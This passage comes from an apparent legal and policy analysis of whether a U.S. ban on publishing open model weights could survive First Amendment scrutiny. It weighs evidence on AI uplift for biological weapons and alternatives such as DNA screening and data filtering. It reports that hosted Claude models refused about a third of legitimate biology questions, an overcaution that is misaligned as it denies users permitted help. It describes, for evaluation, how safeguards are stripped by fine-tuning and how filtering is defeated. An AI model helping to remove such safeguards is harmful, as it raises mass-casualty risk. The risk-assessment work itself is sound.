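The evidence suggests that newer models provide more uplift than those of 2025. They score higher on virology questions, make fewer of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and have helped trained biologists write better protocols. But these are all computer-based results, and in 2025 large gains of this kind came with small and uncertain gains in the laboratory. It is reasonable to expect a repeat of the trial to find an effect larger than 1.4-fold, but nobody has measured it. GovAI adds that even good trials may overestimate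 or underestimate real-world uplift. Real attackers may have more motivation and time than paid volunteers, but they have to work in secret and rarely have a fully equipped laboratory.

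## Estimating what open release adds to the risk

Most uplift trials compare people who use a model with people who have only the internet. A decision about publishing weights calls for a different comparison, because a would-be attacker who cannot get one model can download another or try a hosted one. Nobody has directly measured how much a particular release adds to those options. Developers have tested how dangerous an open model can become after someone alters it, and forecasters have estimated the biological risk from AI as a whole, but turning either into a figure for one release takes a good deal of guesswork.

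### From a capable model to deaths

For a published model to cause deaths, it must be able to help someone make a pathogen, and downloaders must be able to remove its safeguards. Someone who wants to kill a great many people must then use it. That person also needs materials and laboratory skill, has to avoid arrest, and must end up with a pathogen that spreads. Even then, the release made no difference if the attacker could have done equally well with an older open model or a textbook.

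These conditions multiply. The expected number of deaths that a release adds each year is roughly

*N* × *w* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *e* × *D*

*N* is the number of people who could obtain and run the model, and *w* is the share of them who attempt an attack in a given year. *q*₁ is the chance that an attempt produces a usable pathogen with the published model, and *q*₀ is the chance with the best alternative. *e* is the chance that an epidemic follows, and *D* is the average number of deaths if it does. If any factor is zero, the release adds nothing. Errors also multiply, so if three of the factors could each be ten times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 1,000.

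A court would need evidence on every factor, since the Supreme Court sent *Turner* back for more evidence when the government could support only the first half of its forecast. There is good evidence that downloaders can remove safeguards, but it is much harder to say how much protection is lost when they do. If hosted safeguards stop few attackers, publishing the weights removes little protection. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found that two hosted Claude models refused about a third of legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. His tests measured refusals and the content of answers, and he cautions that they do not show any reduction in biological risk.

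The evidence is weakest on how many people would attempt an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Righetti's model covers attacks by one to five people that start an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He assumes that in a given year about three in 10 million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus, as would about three in 100 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Nobody can check these rates against experience, and if both were a tenth as high, the estimated risk would be too.

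Righetti puts the current chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year. He supposes that AI enables another ten percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. On those assumptions, the chance rises to about one percent a year, and his central estimate of annual deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000. His 90 percent ranges overlap considerably, running from 146 to 35,000 deaths without this AI help and from about 1,200 to 305,000 with it.

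Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that the share of graduates who would attempt an attack doubles, because people may be more willing to try if they expect to succeed. Uplift trials measure only skill, so they don't test this assumption. It matters because his model multiplies skill by willingness. Raising the graduates' laboratory success rate to ten percent alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one in a million alone leaves them below 33,000, but raising both takes them above 100,000.

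Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave similar median estimates, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have moved their estimates closer to his. Even so, some of their ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

Righetti's model estimates how AI capabilities would change the risk if nobody took further precautions. It does not distinguish between open and hosted models, so it is little help in estimating *q*₀, the attacker's chance of success without a particular release.

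### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI published a study of that comparison in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could.

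They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then used OpenAI's best methods to train it further on biology problems and web searching, and compared the result with other models on four biology tests.

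On four tests, the altered model generally did better than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, though often not by much. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at finding errors in protocols. On troubleshooting experiments, it beat all three by a statistically significant margin. It did worse than OpenAI's hosted o3 model on three of the four tests. In separate tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

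Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open models. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had retrained gpt-oss for biology and let it search the web, but had mostly tested rival models as their developers released them. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the comparison probably exaggerated the difference. Testing all the models the same way might have shown that gpt-oss added even less risk.

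The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk, so releasing a model no better than o3 seemed acceptable. But o3 had outscored nearly all expert virologists, and OpenAI kept some control over how people used o3 that it gave up with gpt-oss. The study also had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift.

### The Beam trial

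As part of a November 2026 assessment of its open-weight model Beam, Reflection had people use the model to test whether it would help a novice plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in July. This is the right comparison for marginal risk because an attacker without Beam could have downloaded Kimi K3.

Reflection recruited 20 people with no degree beyond a bachelor's and no background in science or engineering. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They spent five hours writing a plan to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, relying only on their assigned model. An expert then graded the plans on 14 criteria.

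The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so the median in both groups was zero. One Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1, so nearly all of Beam's apparent safety advantage comes from one participant.

Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, which the trial cannot establish. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over the internet. And when one of ten participants scores above zero, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent.

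Refusals may also have affected the result. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65 percent of dangerous biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36 percent. If Beam users scored lower because their model refused requests, the gap in scores would disappear once someone trained the model to stop refusing.

Reflection's stronger evidence is its comparison of 13 open models on standard tests. Beam came eighth on both general molecular biology and advanced biology problems. It tied for third on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, with 52 percent. It came first on a test about human pathogens, with 61 percent, but four other models were within a point of it and all 13 beat the expert reference score of 31 percent. Beam therefore adds little for a person who wants a model with this kind of knowledge, because many other open models already have it.

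### The gap between open and closed models

Comparisons like these work for a model that resembles existing open ones. If a leading company published the weights of its best hosted model, the release would add much more risk, and how much would depend on how soon another open model matched it.

The best estimates of that delay concern cyberattacks and come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that recent open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In July 2026, UK AISI also tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)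 found the model significantly weaker than the newest closed models at cyber tasks.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general capability between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on other organizations' data. There appears to be no published estimate in months for biology.

Test scores suggest that the gap in virology knowledge between open and closed models is small. In Reflection's comparison, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 percent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, about a point below the score reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The two models may have answered different questions, though, and stronger closed models have come out since then.

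Knowledge tests may also miss the differences between models that matter most. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can increasingly run specialized biological design software on their own. This could let more people use such software and let experts try many more designs. Two models with the same score on virology questions could differ considerably in how well they do this work.

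For a court, a short gap between the leading closed models and open ones supports arguments on both sides. Publishing a leading model brings the danger forward by only a few months, but everyone will soon have access to the same dangerous capabilities unless something stops open developers from catching up.

### What forecasters expect

Nobody has observed an AI-assisted pandemic, so the available estimates of its probability rely on judgment. For the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

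The median estimate was 0.3 percent at baseline and 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The experts also considered a more extreme scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if governments and companies adopted a package of safeguards. Companies would have to keep the weights of the most advanced models private and protect the models against attempts to get around their refusals, and suppliers of synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. The survey's summary gives no separate figure for private weights, so a government could not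 attribute the whole reduction in risk to keeping weights private.

Such forecasts vary widely. For a follow-up survey reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters, most of them experts in biosecurity or virology, in connection with the Active Site trial. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter answered one percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

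The median was still 0.3 percent, which is odd because AI had by then passed the virology test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The two medians are not strictly comparable, since the second survey involved a partly different group and a slightly broader definition, which also counted outbreaks causing a trillion dollars in damage. But if forecasters thought this ability multiplied the risk by five, the second median would probably have been higher. They may not have known about the result, or they may have concluded that a high test score matters less than they once thought. Either way, a court should be cautious about treating 1.5 percent as the experts' view of the current risk.

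The forecasters' record on AI is mixed. They expected models to take years longer to pass the virology test than the models did, but they overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. In the second survey, the median prediction was that 27 percent of Active Site's participants who had models would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. Virologists' median prediction, 40 percent, was the furthest off. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts of a major outbreak, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

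Parry and colleagues also asked how high the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median answer was 0.7 percent, which suggests that even a laboratory effect that large would only roughly double or triple the forecast.

### Expected deaths from one release

The first survey's figures can be turned into expected deaths. An epidemic that just meets its threshold kills 100,000 people:

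0.3% × 100,000 = 300 expected deaths a year at the baseline

1.5% × 100,000 = 1,500 expected deaths a year with expert-level AI

The difference is 1,200 deaths a year. This is a minimum, because the question covered every epidemic above the threshold. If the average toll were 2.5 million, Righetti's figure for an epidemic that takes off, the difference would be 30,000.

The 1,200 deaths represent the added risk from AI as a whole, including hosted models whose safeguards attackers have bypassed. The forecasts also cover all human-caused epidemics, and the second survey explicitly included laboratory accidents. To estimate the effect of publishing one model, one has to multiply the 1,200 deaths by the share of the added risk that its release accounts for, and nobody knows that share.

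| Share due to one release | Added deaths a year if an epidemic kills 100,000 | Added deaths a year if it kills 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 120 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 12 | 300 |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 30 |

The results range from about one death a year to 15,000, even though every row uses the same expert forecasts. Varying only the share changes the result by a factor of 500. Disagreement about the forecasts widens the range further. A forecaster who puts the baseline at 0.005 percent expects five deaths a year from all human-caused epidemics of this size, while one who puts it at one percent expects 1,000.

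The gap between open and closed models gives a rough way to limit the share. Suppose a company publishes a model that has just reached expert level, no open model is close, and an open competitor will match it in four to eight months. Suppose also that all of the added risk comes from open models, which overstates the effect of the release. The release then causes the added risk of 1,200 deaths a year to begin four to eight months early:

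1,200 × 4/12 = 400 deaths

1,200 × 8/12 = 800 deaths

These would be one-time totals, because attackers could use the competitor's model instead after that period. If the company published the same model after the competitor had caught up, the added deaths would be close to zero. The risk a release adds therefore depends heavily on its timing as well as on the model.

This calculation uses the general gap because no figure for biology exists, and it assumes that the competitor will arrive on schedule whatever the first company does. That assumption could easily be wrong, because open developers learn from each other's published models and a release might help the competitor arrive sooner. The first release would then also cause some of the later risk.

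### Whether small additions matter

People who doubt that open models are dangerous want critics of open release to show what risk a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models (2024) that a proper risk assessment should start with the threat that exists without the model and the defenses against that threat. They examined published studies of misuse, including some on biological weapons, and found that most did not meet this standard.

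In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues also criticized the biological research as immature and often speculative. In one early exercise they reviewed, students without scientific training asked chatbots for help planning a biological attack. The exercise had no randomly assigned control group using only the internet, so it could not show that the chatbots made a difference.

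Their review is now dated in one respect. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports that within months of the review, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching its high-risk level, and Anthropic found that people did 2.53 times as well on relevant tasks with Claude Opus 4. Both concern hosted models, so they support the view that AI is becoming more dangerous but don't show what another open release adds. The complaint about weak methods still applies, since a trial with 20 participants is among the best direct evidence on that question.

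On the other side, more official bodies and companies now take the danger seriously. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment backed by about 30 countries, noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking such weapons. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues write that government risk teams and developers now treat a major AI-enabled attack as credible. They examine how separate mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one. A company that cannot rule out a danger has good reason to be careful, but under *Brown* that uncertainty counts against the government.

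Small additions can also build up. If each of 12 successive releases raises the chance of an attack by ten percent over the level before it, the chance ends up about three times as high (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), although every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. The standard of comparison does move in practice. In 2025, OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with the open models of the time. In 2026, Reflection compared Beam with models that included gpt-oss.

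A related problem arises when several developers release equivalent models at once. Suppose ten companies do this in the same month. Withholding any single model would not reduce the risk, because an attacker could download one of the other nine. Each company could therefore show that its marginal risk was zero, even though withholding all ten models would remove whatever risk they create together.

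Attackers can already download last year's models, so refusing to release an equivalent one would deprive researchers of it without making anyone safer. It is therefore right to compare a single release with the models available now, but that comparison doesn't show that the accumulated risk from many releases is small. Developers and governments could reduce this problem by also reporting a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before capable chatbots existed.

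The comparison that matters in court would depend partly on what the government restricts. If it bans one company's model, the company can cite every equivalent model already online. If Congress restricts all future releases above a certain capability, the government can rely on the combined risk of the releases the law would actually prevent. That would probably strengthen its case that the harm is substantial, but the law would also restrict much more speech.

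## Whether a ban would reduce the risk and what the alternatives are

Even if a court accepts that published weights could contribute to a biological attack, the government still has to justify banning their publication. A court can strike down a ban because it would prevent little harm or because it would restrict far more speech than necessary. The government has the burden of proof under both intermediate and strict scrutiny, but strict scrutiny requires it to prove more.

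### Fit under intermediate scrutiny

In McCullen v. Coakley, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) applied intermediate scrutiny to the Massachusetts law that kept most people at least 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. Eleanor McCullen and others wanted to talk quietly with women arriving for appointments. Nobody disputed that the state had good reasons to keep the clinics safe and their entrances clear.

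Massachusetts had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech "would fail to achieve the government's interests", though it did not have to choose the least restrictive law that would work. It already had a law against blocking clinic entrances and could ask judges for injunctions against people who broke it. The state said it had tried such methods, but it could not name one prosecution in at least 17 years, and the last injunctions it cited dated from the 1990s. Its evidence of crowding mainly concerned one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, yet the law covered every clinic in the state. The Court agreed with a police captain's testimony that fixed zones would make his officers' job much easier, but said this was not enough to justify the law.

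The Court distinguished Burson v. Freeman (1992), in which it had allowed Tennessee to ban campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. Voter intimidation is hard to detect, and the police generally stay away from the polls, so prosecuting offenders afterward would not have protected voters. People who block a clinic door do it in plain view. Misusing a downloaded model at home is more like voter intimidation, because neither the developer nor the police can see it. The government would therefore have a better reason than Massachusetts did for acting in advance. It would still have to explain why it could not catch an attacker at a more visible step, such as ordering DNA.

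### Least restrictive means under strict scrutiny

*Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) shows how much harder this is under strict scrutiny. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 made it a crime for commercial websites to post sexual material harmful to minors, punishable by up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. A website could defend itself by showing that it had checked visitors' ages, for example by requiring a credit card. The challengers proposed that parents use filtering software instead.

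Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, held that the government had to prove that filters would be less effective than the law, and that pointing out their flaws was not enough. Filters let some pornography through and block some harmless pages, but the government had no evidence of how often. A commission that Congress had created rated two types of filter at 7.4 and 6.5 for effectiveness, and two types of age check at 5.9 and 5.5.

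Foreign websites also counted against the law. One witness estimated that 40 percent of the harmful material came from overseas, and a filter could block that material even though the law did not apply to it. American websites could also move abroad. Kennedy wrote that the government could not defend the law by saying it stopped some of the material, because the question was whether it would stop more than the alternatives would.

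He also refused to start from the protections that already existed and ask whether the law added anything, since that reasoning could justify any restriction. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that parents could already buy filters and that Congress was trying to solve the problem that remained. Their disagreement would matter a great deal in a case about weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban on publishing weights would prevent 20 percent of the attacks that publication would otherwise cause, and that screening DNA orders would prevent 50 percent. If the two measures work independently, together they would prevent 60 percent:

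50% + (20% × 50%) = 60%

Under Kennedy's approach, a court compares the ban's 20 percent with screening's 50 percent, and the ban fails. The government would prefer to compare the 60 percent from both measures together with the 50 percent from screening alone. Those ten points might matter a great deal if the harm is a pandemic. But if any additional benefit were enough, the government could keep adding restrictions as long as each one helped a little.

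Kennedy was also concerned that the trial judge's factual findings dated from 1999. He thought five years was a long time on the internet and wanted the parties to update the record. This concern applies even more to AI, because a single foreign release of model weights during the litigation could change how much a ban would accomplish.

### Kimi K3 and the reach of American law

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Even skeptics rated the model about equal to the best publicly available models from early that year, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026). Four days after the release, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that officials were again considering a ban over cybersecurity concerns, and that downloads could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

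Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a July 27 statement that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. A ban on publishing the weights of American models would at least keep some weights away from attackers, but it would accomplish little if they could download an equally useful foreign model.

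The government also lacks an obvious way to ban the foreign files. Stout explains that putting a company on the Entity List, a federal list of parties subject to export restrictions, limits what Americans may send to the company but does not stop them from downloading its models. The export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain. The main emergency-powers statute exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption to block parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could pass a new law, but by November the administration was considering a disclosure rule for companies that use Chinese models.

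The June 2026 export order on two of Anthropic's hosted models had a similar problem. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried the government. The government lifted the order within three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the availability of comparable models, but Anthropic had also agreed to add safeguards, and that may have mattered more.

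### The argument about the next release

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a ban is meant to stop the release of models more dangerous than any that people can already download, not to recall Kimi K3. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues against holding open models back, but it acknowledges that the most advanced models may pose new and unfamiliar risks, while the risks of older models are increasingly well understood. Open models are four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability, so withholding a leading American model might delay attackers' access by about that long.

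That could be enough under intermediate scrutiny, which does not require a law to solve the whole problem. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the Court let Texas start with websites that carry a high proportion of sexual material and leave out search engines, as the Federalist Society's summary notes. The government would still have to show that the delay reduced the danger directly and materially, as Turner requires. Under strict scrutiny, it would also have to overcome Kennedy's reasoning about foreign websites. Gaps in the law could also make a court doubt the government's motives, as similar gaps did in the video-game case.

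How much a delay of a few months helps depends on what people do with the time. Developers could test the model, and DNA suppliers could update their screening software. But Amodei warns that AI might soon help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case. If he is right, the slowness of defense makes open release more dangerous, but it also means that a delay of several months would be too short to build most of the defenses.

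American policy can also affect how quickly foreign models catch up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, or training its own model on Fable's answers. Stout reports that Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Since Fable was a hosted model, a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented this. A ban might still slow foreign developers somewhat, because they could learn more from a published model than from a hosted one.

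### What a ban on whole models would stop

People use open models for many purposes that have nothing to do with pathogens. In comments to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) reported that companies such as Dell and Wells Fargo were beginning to use them for internal software and information. Start-ups adapt them because they cannot afford to train their own. Developers also told the organization that frequent changes to hosted models make it hard to keep a product stable. By December 2023, people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 100 million times. Stout adds that small models running on personal devices may be the only affordable way to protect billions of people from phishing and other attacks.

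A ban on every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would stop many such uses, regardless of what information about biology the model can provide. It could therefore violate the rule in McCullen against laws when a substantial part of their burden on speech does not advance the government's goal.

A ban that applied only to models that tested above a set level of biological capability would burden much less speech, but the level would be hard to choose. All 13 open models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference score on a test about human pathogens. A ban on every model that outscores experts on that test would therefore cover models no more capable than those already online. To prevent much harm, the government would have to set the threshold above the best open model and raise it whenever a better one appeared abroad. It would also need a test that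 measures help with the difficult steps, since high scores on knowledge tests did not lead to clear success in Active Site's laboratory.

The narrower rule has a legal disadvantage too, because a court is more likely to call it content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and verify the customer's identity. These checks work whichever model the customer used, so publishing weights does not disable them. They also leave developers free to publish, and a developer would probably propose them first as an alternative to a ban.

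Current screening has serious gaps. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got the FBI's approval to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in Science that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software missed. After its makers improved the software, it caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. This improvement is encouraging because it shows that suppliers can fix some gaps once they know about them.

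Screening works only if suppliers do it. A 2024 White House policy required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, but it did not cover private buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A government that banned publishing weights without first requiring all suppliers to screen would resemble Massachusetts, which had not seriously used the tools it had. The government could answer that screening does not reach foreign suppliers or stop someone who obtains a pathogen some other way.

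Nobody has a good estimate of how much screening alone would reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute survey's forecast covered the combined effect of screening and keeping weights private, so the government could not use it to prove that screening would be less effective than a ban.

### Removing hazardous biology from training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might contain hazardous biology. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless.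 Filtering added less than one percent to the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate whether a model has related dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on biological text, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

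However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a question, and an attacker could connect a model to a search engine. Adding a second safeguard helped, but none of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Their models were also small, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the four-option questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right. A more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed.

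OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is another reason to be cautious about relying on data filtering. The company said it had filtered hazardous biological material from the model's training data, yet its researchers brought the model close to o3's level on biology with further training and web searches. OpenAI's filter may have been less strict than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so this result does not show that stricter filtering would fail.

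Newer methods try to store dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model that the developer can delete before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) tested this on small models and found that restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as with an older method. Amodei mentions more recent research of this kind by Anthropic and AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer.

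A law that required filtering would let developers publish, so it would restrict less speech than a ban. It would still restrict what their models may contain, and a court might consider that content-based as well. Filtering would also make the models less useful to virologists and vaccine researchers. Developers have to filter before release, because they cannot remove knowledge from copies that people have already downloaded.

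### Staged access and testing before release

Developers can widen access to a model gradually. SmarterX describes a proposal by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab to start with a monitored online service and publish the weights only if the evidence from each stage supports going further. Özcan and colleagues also want to move beyond a simple choice between open and closed models.

Staged access may reveal problems early, while the developer can still withdraw the model, but that protection ends when the developer publishes the weights. Giving the weights only to approved researchers is also risky. Meta did this with its first Llama model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. Staged access therefore works best while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets vetted biologists use abilities that it withholds from everyone else.

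People who disagree about much else support testing models before release. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy called banning open models "a terrible idea" but argued that they should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, including Chinese ones. Amodei would require testing for all sufficiently capable models and use the results to determine whether open ones are more dangerous.

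A useful test would have to imitate an attacker by removing the safeguards and retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even then, the result could become outdated after release if someone found a better way to retrain the model or connected it to new biological software. American law cannot make a foreign company test a model it publishes abroad. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, but thinks China might agree to it because a pandemic would threaten China too.

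A testing rule is a licensing scheme if a company needs a good result to get permission to publish, but not if it only has to run the test and report the result. Vagle argues that any licensing of weights should include First Amendment protections even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court described some of these protections in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly and either issue a license or go to court, where they had the burden of proving that the film was unprotected. Under a similar rule for weights, a developer would not have to wait indefinitely for an agency to decide.

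### Penalties for misuse

Federal law already allows life imprisonment for making or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or for attempting to do so. Another statute makes it a crime to distribute information about making weapons of mass destruction while intending it to help with a violent federal crime, or knowing that a particular recipient plans to use it for one. Someone who adapted an open model for a terrorist could violate that statute, but a developer that published the same model for everyone normally would not.

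Courts usually prefer punishing those who misuse speech to silencing those who publish it. But punishment comes too late if the first sign of a crime is an epidemic, and it may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Penalties are more useful if the police can learn of a plan early, for example from a DNA supplier that reports a suspicious order.

### Positions on open weights

In response to the debate over Kimi K3, 25 companies and organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Reflection, published a letter on July 24 called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By July 27 it had 77 signers, according to PPC Land. The signers concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban because they think defenders need models as good as the attackers' and outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses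 in models they can inspect.

That argument is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, which the letter never mentions. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours, whereas vaccinating a population takes months or years. Amodei, who did not sign, agreed that open models increase competition and give customers more control, but doubted that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, while companies with closed models would benefit if the government restricted their open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others warned that tighter scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture.

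In its statement, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. Besides testing, it supports keeping powerful chips out of China and cracking down on large-scale distillation. These measures would slow the development of foreign models, so they might do more than a ban on American releases to limit what attackers can download, although they would not affect models already online.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without violating antitrust law if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Companies want this permission, and each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. Companies could decline the offer, so it would burden speech much less than a ban. But it would also increase the number of open releases, and its safety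 would depend heavily on the quality of the evaluations.

Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The weights are a poor chokepoint. An essay in Just Security points out that export controls on an open model would require its developer to check who downloads it, which defeats the purpose of open release, and would do little about misuse within the United States.

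None of these proposals includes a general ban on publishing weights. In McCullen, the Court noted that no other state had a law like Massachusetts's, which made it suspect that the state had dismissed milder options too readily. A developer challenging a general ban could similarly point out that even Anthropic, which worries about biological attacks and competes with open models, prefers testing.

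## The three standards applied to one restriction

Congress has not banned the publication of model weights, so this section applies the three standards to the hypothetical law below, which is much narrower than a general ban. If the government could not defend this law, it would have little chance of defending a broader one.

### The statute and its first challenger

Under the hypothetical statute, a developer must notify a federal board of biologists, AI researchers and security officials before publishing the weights of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The board has 60 days to test the model with the safeguards removed. If it finds that the model gives meaningful help toward a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties, nobody may publish the weights. If it makes no such finding in that time, the developer may publish them.

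Under the statute, a model provides meaningful help only if a person with some scientific training is substantially more likely to complete a difficult step with it than with the internet and the models anyone can already download. The board therefore could not ban a model that only matches Kimi K3. The developer of a banned model may still offer it from its own servers, and may retrain it and submit it again. The developer can also challenge the finding in a federal appeals court, which must rule within 90 days, and the government bears the burden of proof.

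In this hypothetical, Congress passes the law in December 2026 after hearings and finds that publishing such models endangers national security. The first developer to sue wants to publish a model that matches the best hosted models and is well ahead of every open one. This is close to the government's best case, because publishing a model that already had open equivalents would add little risk.

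### The evidence on each side

The government can show fairly well that models help people with biological tasks on a computer. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were more than three times as accurate with models as without them, and biologists wrote better virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview. In September Anthropic judged that a later model could help people with basic technical training. This analysis assumes that the board's tests of the new model gave similar results. The government can also point out that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and that experts in the survey forecast a fivefold increase in epidemic risk if AI matched top virologists.

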